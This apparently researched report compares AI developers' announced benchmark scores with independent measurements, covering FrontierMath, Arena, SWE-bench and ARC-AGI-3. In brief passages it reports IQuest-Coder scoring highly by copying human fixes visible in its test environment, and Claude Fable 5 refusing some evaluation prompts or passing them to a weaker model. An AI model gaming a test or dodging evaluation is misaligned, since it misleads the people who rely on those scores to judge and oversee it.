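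The choice of models matters more. Anthropic's entry in the table is Opus 4.1, not the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic scored that model at 65% and Epoch AI at 55%, a gap that would easily have failed the test. Epoch AI acknowledges that one model per developer does not cover the full range of models or reporting practices. The table therefore can't show how often the models it leaves out have similar gaps.

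Testers can also agree easily on GPQA Diamond scores because the test has fixed questions with four answer options each, which leaves them little to choose besides the prompt and a few settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that four public implementations used four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Scores were much the same anyway. Agreement on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence that scores agree on coding tests, where the harness affects them much more.

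Scores on the test are also nearing the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.8% in Epoch AI's August 2026 run, according to LLMReference, a site that copies Epoch AI's data. A developer could overstate that score by at most 4.2 points, so repeating the study with today's models would reveal less about developers' accuracy than the original did.

### A wider comparison finds a five-point gap

In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared developers' scores with independent ones on 15 benchmarks. Donahue was trying to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones and wanted to know whether developers' own scores distorted the answer. The study combined 5,031 independent scores from Artificial Analysis, 2,315 developers' scores collected by the website LLM Stats, and a mixture of 353 scores from Epoch AI. The combined data included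 only 194 cases in which the same model had both a developer's score and an independent one on the same benchmark.

In these 194 pairs, developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR reports a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points and a longer tail of differences on the side of over-reporting. That interval implies that individual differences have a standard deviation of about 11 points. So there were probably many pairs in which the two scores agreed or the developer's was lower, and a smaller number with very large gaps.

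The weak point is how developers' scores were paired with independent ones. Sources give the same model different names, and a developer may have tested a variant or reasoning setting that the independent tester did not. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names and, where a source did not describe its test setup, judged whether the two setups were alike. Gemini 3 Flash was the only verifier. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a way of selecting variants that favours reasoning models, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers. These could move the average in either direction. The pairs also overlap because a model can appear on several benchmarks, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the interval shows.

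SPAR illustrates its method with MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. It wrongly calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the overall average, which is 25 times larger. But a 0.2-point difference would be ordinary in Epoch AI's table. Both studies may be right if developers' scores match independent ones well on GPQA Diamond and less well on other tests.

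Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how much they over-reported (p = 0.29 in SPAR's summary, 0.13 in the project's description). This gives a tracker no reason to treat developers from one country as less reliable, though it doesn't prove that the two groups are equally accurate.

Donahue is less convincing on how over-reporting affects estimates of the gap between the two countries, which range from 1.4% to 6.8%. Donahue attributes the smallest estimate to its use of only independent scores, which removes inflation by developers. But the largest, from Artificial Analysis' index, also excludes developers' scores, so the difference between the two estimates must have other causes, such as the choice and weighting of tests.

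*Balance of Benchmarks* has a larger set of matched scores, but nobody has published an average gap from it. The paper pairs 824 Artificial Analysis scores with developers' scores for the same model and benchmark to study how much weight repeated measurements should get. In a related experiment, adding Artificial Analysis' scores to a ranking of 354 models based on developers' scores moved models by about four to six places on average. Part of that movement came from the extra weight that benchmarks receive when two parties measure them, not from disagreement about the models.

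### Most scores have nothing to compare them with

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working on how people report AI evaluations, has built the largest collection of such results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database, which held more than 200,000 results in a common format by May 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same project for an audit in June 2026. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, though they count different things.

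The audit covered 101,955 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its headline percentages have very different denominators.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party has reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark |
| At least one basic setup detail is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 51.9% (94) | 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation |
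| The same, counted by model and benchmark | 7.2% | About 900 combinations with results from several parties |
| Setup details filled in, developers' results | 0.0% on average | 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider reported |
| Setup details filled in, outsiders' results | 16.6% on average | The same 180 combinations |

In most of the 98.2% of cases with results from only one party, that party is an outsider, so the figure is not the share of developers' claims that nobody has checked. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for example, 383 of the 401 models have only independent results, six have only a developer's result, and 12 have both. Leaderboards run many models on tests that the developers never mention. The more useful number for judging developers is 180, the number of combinations for which the collection has both a developer's result and an independent one, which is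 fewer than one in 250.

Results reported only by developers are most common on benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They make up 15.1% of results on those benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The lack of a second measurement is a problem here because the harness has a large effect on agents' scores.

The 51.9% is how often organisations' scores disagreed, not how often developers exaggerated. Sometimes neither organisation built the model. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models under one name. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats collects developers' own figures, so the lower score is probably the developer's.

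Some of the disagreements may also come from faulty matching. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand and found that their software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. They warn that treating two different benchmarks as one could inflate the number of apparent disagreements.

Their five-point threshold also doesn't account for chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 full runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, in which a language model grades the results. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If repeated runs follow a normal distribution with that spread, two runs of the same model in the same setup will differ by more than five points about half the time. Two organisations could therefore disagree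 on this benchmark about as often as the audit found, even if they ran the same test in the same way. Most benchmarks vary less between runs, but the threshold is the same for all of them.

The rate had fallen by November 2026, when a snapshot of EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, the live site built on the same collection, showed only 21% of comparisons between parties exceeding the threshold. By then the collection had grown from 50,461 to 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 92% of them from outsiders, and the share with a missing setup detail had fallen from 96.5% to 78%. The site does not give the number of comparisons behind the 21%, and new sources or rules may account for much of the change. "Half of all scores disagree" would be a poor summary of the evidence, and even in June it applied to only 181 groups of scores.

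Larger gaps can occur when organisations use different software for the same test. Batzner and colleagues cite an early model, LLaMA 65B, with reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, a difference that others traced to the evaluation software. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 cases, found in 50 code repositories, in which two programs gave different values for success, cost or time for matched evidence such as the same model output. One pair differed by 24.6 percentage points in the success rate. Because these cases were found by searching for discrepancies, they show how large such gaps can be but not how common they are.

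Batzner and colleagues also tested whether reruns reproduce published independent results. They ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite, and compared the score for each answer with the official record. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, which fits ordinary random variation in the models' answers. On another benchmark, they could not compare scores because the same recipe had selected different examples. On a third, the official records for one family of models contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but positive scores. Since reruns can differ even with public code and public models, a difference between a developer's score and an outsider's is not by itself evidence that the developer exaggerated.

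The finding that developers' results have 0.0% of the basic setup details, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, covers only what reached the database. A developer may have given these details in an appendix that the software never read. Outsiders also do poorly by this measure. Batzner and colleagues found that the service or software used to run the model is unknown for 98% of all results in their collection, most of which come from outsiders.

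### Whether a claim can be checked at all

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether readers could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. The audit covered 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on six criteria and judged 21% of them, about 13, to be directly verifiable. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to what they needed to repeat it.

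Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are a small sample. The result also depends on the auditor's standard. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 HELM reports on a three-point scale, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The HELM reports come from an outside evaluator, so Mahule's numbers do not cover only developers' claims.

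Both audits examine whether outsiders have the records and instructions they need to check that a result is authentic and repeatable. Neither estimates how many claims are false. An unverifiable claim may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the documents.

Developers seldom publish third-party evaluations of their models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and finds that only eight include a third-party evaluation. Developers reran the comparison models under one setup for only eight of the reports, and they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports for 22. Copying also creates false agreement. If a score in four reports was copied from a fifth, a tracker that collects all five has only one measurement.

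### Why these findings are compatible

The largest difference in Epoch AI's table is 2.8 points, so none of its eight comparisons would count as a disagreement under the five-point threshold that Reuel and colleagues use. The two studies found gaps at such different rates mainly because they compared different things. Epoch AI compared each developer's score with that of a single careful tester, using well-known models and a simple test. Reuel and colleagues compared scores from any organisations that had reported the same model and benchmark, even if they had used different software or tested different variants.

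Epoch AI could confirm all eight GPQA Diamond scores, even though only 21% of claims could be verified from their documents, because it did not need the developers' prompts. It had access to the questions and the models, so it wrote its own prompt and measured the scores again. Outsiders cannot do this for a claim about an internal model or a private test, where the documents are the only evidence. Even with a public test, an outsider who doesn't know the developer's settings often cannot explain a different score, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

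Donahue's average of 5.0 points is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's 0.7, whose plausible range ends at about 2.5. Some of the difference must come from the benchmarks. If developers and outsiders differ more on tests that are sensitive to prompts and harnesses, a mixture of 15 benchmarks will have a larger average gap than GPQA Diamond alone. Mismatched pairs, real exaggeration, or heavier tuning by developers may also contribute, but Donahue's data do not separate these causes.

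These comparisons also assume that the independent score is correct, but it may be wrong. According to the change log of *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and models then scored significantly higher. Anyone who compared developers' coding scores with Epoch AI's before then would have blamed the developers for a gap that Epoch AI's older setup partly caused. Independent testers also cannot always be sure which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

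The scores that outsiders have checked are not a random sample. Outsiders tend to retest prominent models on popular benchmarks, where developers can expect a badly wrong number to be caught. Scores on obscure tests get less attention, and developers may be less careful with them. But people may also be more likely to investigate and publicise a suspicious-looking result, which would make the known gaps larger than the typical one. There is no good estimate of which effect is stronger.

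How closely a developer's score matches an independent one depends on the kind of test. On a fixed set of questions with clear answers, such as GPQA Diamond, the evidence suggests that an outsider will usually get within a few points of the developer's score. That is close enough for tracking a long-term trend, but not for deciding which of two close models leads. On tests of agents and tests graded by language models, a five-point lead in a developer's own table could come from a difference in harness or even from variation between runs. A tracker that puts such scores beside independent ones without labeling them could show progress when only the tester had changed.

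## Why have some announced scores fallen when others tested the model?

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Four months later, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that customers could use and got about 10%. Developers' scores and independent ones usually differ by only one to five points. Outsiders can usually identify at least some of the causes of large falls. The announced score may come from a different version of the model, a bigger computing budget, other questions or a better harness. The developer may also have picked the score from many attempts, or the model may have had access to the answers.

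### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a program checks the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that other leading models were scoring under 2% on the benchmark when OpenAI presented o3. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's result for o3, which was lower than OpenAI's, to April 18, 2025.

In December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that o3 had passed 25% with aggressive computing settings, which let a model reason for longer or make more attempts at each problem. Most headlines left out this qualification. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published the same day also included a lower score, which matches Epoch AI's. Since both December scores came from OpenAI at the same time, the computing budget alone could explain most of the fall.

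The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list extra computing and a more powerful internal harness as possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model had a similar gap. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported 32% for it with a Python tool, and Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python code, so access to Python probably doesn't explain the difference. Its limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem might explain some of it. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold, to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because models kept reaching the old one. An earlier limit of about 100,000 tokens may have cut off some of o3's longer attempts.

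Epoch AI's third possible reason is that the questions had changed. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. This can't be the whole explanation. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, so if the later set included all the old problems and o3 solved none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI had also removed ten problems from the private set to publish them, but even if o3 had solved all ten, it would still have 35 correct answers, or 12%. The change of questions could be the main reason only if o3 solved almost none of the new problems.

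The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a preview of o3 in December, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that all the released computing levels were smaller than the one it had tested. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, who said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's puzzles too. This is the best evidence that the version mattered, because the same outsider tested both models, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new training from that of the lower computing level.

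### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, which raised a more serious suspicion. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI was still finalising that set after OpenAI announced o3, so nobody could have checked the 25% score on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

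Under its contract, Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. It asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. *The Benchmark Trap* says that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the promise, and the drop in the score is weak evidence that the company kept it. A model that had memorised the solutions could repeat them without a large computing budget, and the released o3 would probably have repeated many of them too.

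The holdout set now allows a more direct test, since a model trained on the solutions should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the holdout problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. FrontierMath has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and an extra set of very hard problems, Tier 4.

| Problem set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
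|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the one on Tier 4 is the opposite of what contamination would produce. But with only 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers, the difference between the two scores there has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The test could reliably distinguish an advantage from chance only if it were about 15 points or more. The test also provides no evidence about o3, a different model from more than a year earlier.

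Looking up published work is a milder way to get a problem right without doing all the intended mathematics. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows web searches, so the answer counts, but the problem was easier than its author intended.

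### FrontierMath scores since o3

Independently measured scores on FrontierMath passed o3's announced 25% within a year. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives 29% as the best result on a single run by October 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records 40.7% as the best score for that year, close to the forecasters' median guess of 40%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4.

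In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty problems that made up 42% of its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

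Most or all of the rise from 50% to 87% on the lower tiers may come from the repairs rather than from a better model. If models earned no credit on the faulty problems, as Epoch AI assumes when it converts old scores, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% becomes about 88%. The same conversion raises o3's 10% to about 18% and its announced 25% to about 44%. Both o3 scores were therefore too low as measures of how much sound mathematics the model could do, though the ratio between them stays the same.

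In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so the score corresponds to 40 correct answers, and the benchmark can no longer measure much improvement among the top models. The same post also gave scores for competing models, and these were less stable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours, and was 83% the next day. These percentages fit 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Fortune that it always checks results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. But these scores changed after the post was public, so the score a reader copied for Fable 5.1 depended on when they viewed the page.

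### How far settings alone can move a score

The drop in o3's score had several causes. Epoch AI's experiments change one setting at a time, which shows how much each can affect a score. On GPQA Diamond, scores varied by six points across different prompts and temperatures, a range that chance could explain.

The Decoder reports in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored between roughly 55% and 72% with three different harnesses. A developer that reports its result with the best harness and an outsider that uses a standard one could easily differ by ten points without either making a mistake. Epoch AI warns that adapting the harness to each model also risks tuning it to the test itself, so that part of the gain would disappear on new tasks.

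Small changes can decide a ranking when models are close. For FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files and follow the conventions of the code it was editing. OpenAI disclosed this in *GPT-6 Astra*, saying that the instruction was similar to one in its own coding product and that it had not been optimised for the test. On the main version of FrontierCode, Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4%. An instruction that raised any one model's score by half a point would put that model first. The harness had a much larger effect on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score.

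For models that anyone can download, the company that hosts the model can matter more than any of these. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosts. Scores were around 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others, with the same questions and nominally the same model. The low scores came from hosts that limited the number of requests, cut answers short or returned empty ones. In this experiment Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids on its own hub, so the spread is wider than a careful tester would see. It also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, so a first independent score from launch week is more likely to be too low than one from a month later.

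### Meta's Llama 4 on Arena

OpenAI tuned o3 after announcing its score, whereas Meta announced a score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it did not release. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating that put Maverick second on Arena, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Arena then tested the version that developers could download, and it ranked around 32nd.

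Arena said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. Meta acknowledged promoting scores from a version that developers could not get, according to *Nobody's Perfect*. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, had left the company by January 2026, when he said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as *The Benchmark Trap* recounts. His remark does not identify the benchmarks.

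If LeCun's account is right, the launch post misled readers even if every score in it was authentic. A table with one column per model implies that a single model achieved all the scores in the column. If a company fills the column with scores from separate chat, coding and mathematics versions, it describes a model that nobody can use. An outsider who tests the released model will find lower scores on most rows, but rerunning any one of the company's tests on the variant used for that test would not expose the problem.

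*The Leaderboard Illusion* documented that Meta also tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release. Luck probably played only a small part in the fall to 32nd place, because picking the best of 27 equally good variants adds about 20 rating points, and the thirty places between the two versions spanned many more. Voters evidently liked the experimental version's style, which Meta did not put into the model it released.

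Arena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as Arena has room for. This answers the complaint that the rules favoured particular companies, but the statistical problem would remain under equal access. If every company submitted 27 variants and published the best one, every company's score would be too high, and the scores would tend to fall in later tests.

### The best of ten equal models

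Suppose Larch, the imaginary company, builds ten equally good variants of its model. Each would average 80% on a benchmark if Larch repeated the test forever. In a single test, chance moves each score up or down with a standard error of 2.7 points, a typical figure for GPQA Diamond. Larch tests each variant once and announces the highest score.

Measure the errors in standard errors and assume that they follow a normal distribution. The chance that one variant's error is below some value x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal probability. The highest of the ten is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, at x = 1.50, so the best variant is as likely as not to score at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher, because very large errors pull it up:

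E = ∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all values of x. Multiplying by 2.7 gives 4.2 points, so Larch would on average announce about 84% for a model whose true score is 80%, without altering any results. The same calculation gives these averages for other numbers of variants.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 2.7 |
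|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.8 |

Going from one variant to ten adds 4.2 points to the announced score, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 2.6 more. With ten variants, the announced score has an 82% chance of being at least 2.7 points too high and a 21% chance of being at least 5.4 points too high.

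An outsider who tests the winning variant again will get about 80% on average, so the announced score will seem to fall by four points. This can happen without any misconduct. If Larch used the first round of tests only to choose a variant, then tested that variant again and published the second score, the expected overstatement would be zero.

The figure of 4.2 points assumes that Larch tested each variant once and that the variants' errors were independent. A single pass through 198 questions by a model that gets 83% right has a standard error of at most 2.7 points. If Larch averaged 16 passes per variant, as Epoch AI does for most models, the error would fall to a quarter of that and the overstatement to about one point. The overstatement would also be smaller if the variants tended to get the same questions right by luck, because their scores would then rise and fall together.

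Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the highest score partly selects for a better model. If the true abilities of the ten variants had a spread of 2.7 points, equal to the measurement error, the winner would on average score 5.9 points above the typical variant. Half of that gap would be real improvement and half luck, and an outsider's test would remove only the luck. Developers can therefore reasonably test many variants, but the number tested should be reported with the score.

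OpenAI notes in the Astra post that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting. A customer can choose the best setting too, so this fairly describes what the product can do. But the maximum includes a little of the same luck, which matters more on small tests. On Tier 4's 41 problems, a model that solves 83% has a standard error of about 5.9 points. If three settings were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about five points too high on average.

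Repeated attempts can raise a score much further if the tester counts a problem as solved whenever any attempt succeeds. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the old Tier 4, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that each run solved six problems. Together the runs solved eight different problems, which raised the score from 13% to 17%. Across all models and runs up to October 2025, 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once, about twice the share solved in the best single run. This kind of score helps show which problems current models can sometimes solve, and Epoch AI labels it as a separate measure. Listing it with single-run scores would be misleading, because a user without the answers can't tell which attempt was right.

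### Answers within the model's reach

A model can also reach a high score by finding the answers during the test. IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), beat much larger rivals at fixing bugs on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, a developer who posts as Xeophon traced the score to the test environment, which apparently contained each project's complete version history, including changes made after the bug report. The model could read the human programmers' fix and copy it.

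IQuest-Coder attracted attention for several days before anyone noticed that its test environment included the code's later history. The score was authentic, and another team using the same faulty environment would have reproduced it. A team that removed the later history would have measured the model's ability to fix bugs. Reading the runs exposed the problem, but outsiders can do that only if the developer publishes its logs or they repeat the test and look at what the model did.

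Training can also inflate a benchmark score without leaking any answers. *The Benchmark Trap* reports a suspicion that developers select training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems, which would make a model better at the benchmark than at the general skill. The model would then score lower on unseen problems of a different style, and neither the developer nor the tester could easily tell how much of the drop came from overfitting and how much from the new problems being harder.

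### A score that mostly held and an explanation that did not

In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore research company, announced that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had scored about 41% on ARC-AGI-1. HRM is tiny by current standards, with 27 million parameters, and learned from about 1,000 puzzles without any prior training on text. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, gives the score as 40.3% and compares it with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presented the network as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation" and attributed its performance to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow planning module guides a fast one that works out details.

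ARC Prize tested HRM on its hidden puzzles and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a cost of $148.50, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was nine points below HRM's score on the public puzzles. ARC Prize considered this drop on the high side of normal variation, noting that it had never matched the two sets for difficulty. It would have expected a system fitted to the public puzzles to score around 10% or less. Chance could also explain part of the drop. With 400 public puzzles and 100 hidden ones, the difference has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so a gap of at least nine points would appear about once in eleven comparisons even if the two sets were equally hard.

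The confirmed score weakens the case that HRM beat o3-mini-high. ARC Prize's verified scores for commercial models come from hidden puzzles, so o3-mini-high's 34.5% probably does too. If so, HRM's comparable score is 32%, and it roughly ties with o3-mini-high instead of beating it by six points. That is still impressive for such a small network.

ARC Prize then changed one component of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles. HRM produces a draft answer, then either stops or feeds the draft back into itself for another pass. It also trains on many altered copies of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colours, and takes a majority vote over its answers to the copies.

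| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two-module network | Within about 5 points of HRM, without tuning |
| One extra pass over the draft answer, instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training with many passes, then answering in a single pass | More than 15 points higher than training with one pass |
| Training only on the 400 puzzles of the evaluation set, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
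| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the maximum score |

HRM's brain-inspired design contributed little to its performance. Most of the performance came from repeated refinement during training, which the paper had barely documented, and from learning the particular puzzles it would be tested on. Each ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, and HRM trained on those examples but never on the test answers, so this was not contamination. But it limits the claim of general reasoning, because HRM identifies each puzzle by a code learned in training and can't attempt a puzzle that was not part of its training run.

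A tracker that recorded HRM's announced score would not have been far off, since the hidden test confirmed most of it. But anyone who read the score as evidence that hierarchical networks are a new route to general intelligence would have been wrong. Rerunning the benchmark would not have revealed this mistake. Finding it took a series of experiments with the code, which Sapient had made public.

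Researchers still disagree about what HRM does when it refines an answer. According to Poggio Lab's post, the model does refine its answers rather than guessing and checking. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) interprets the same behaviour as guessing. The paper reports that giving HRM more and better guesses, by altering the input, the training data and the training runs, raised its accuracy on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. Unlike Larch, the system doesn't use the correct answers to choose among its guesses, so the higher score reflects a real ability, though it requires more computing.

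The same question has come up about HRM's smaller successors, the Tiny Recursive Models. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) note in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that these models perform strongly for their size, but that it was unclear how much of the performance came from their design and how much from the computing they use at test time.

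## When is the independent measurement the misleading one?

Independent evaluators can also misjudge a model. Their software may withhold something the model has in normal use, or the score may depend on a judgement about what counts as success. If the test contains errors, careful evaluators will all get the same wrong score. Trackers ran into each of these problems in 2026.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3

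ARC-AGI-3, the game-based version of ARC Prize's benchmark, doesn't tell the model the rules or the goal of a game. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. This is a demanding standard, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

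Leading models did very badly at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the hidden games. ARC Prize studied 160 recorded attempts, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed the scores to the error patterns ARC Prize found. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of only 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that such results were an artefact that would disappear once models had better memory.

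OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the memory problem to the test software, based on records of Sol's games. Sol reasons in private before each action, and the official harness deleted that reasoning afterward. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

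OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and, when the history grew too long, replaced it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that evaluators should use the settings customers get in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

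ARC Prize had deliberately kept its harness simple. According to The Decoder, the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build task-specific software around it. A test with Duke University supported this concern. A hand-crafted harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a familiar game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's two settings, however, are not hand-crafted for any game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. The official harness may not have been neutral in the first place, since it may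 have used an older type of interface to OpenAI's models, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

The Decoder's headline comparison is also flawed, because it uses scores from different sets of games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public ones. Sol had done better on the public games with the official harness too, scoring 13.3% against 7.8% on the hidden games. If the two settings had raised Sol's hidden score by the same factor as its public score, 2.9, it would have scored about 22%, below Opus 5.

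A more elaborate harness could raise the score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 95.35% for Sol on the public games, using a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, so luck contributed something. ARC Prize has not verified the result. Still, the same model scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same public games with three different harnesses.

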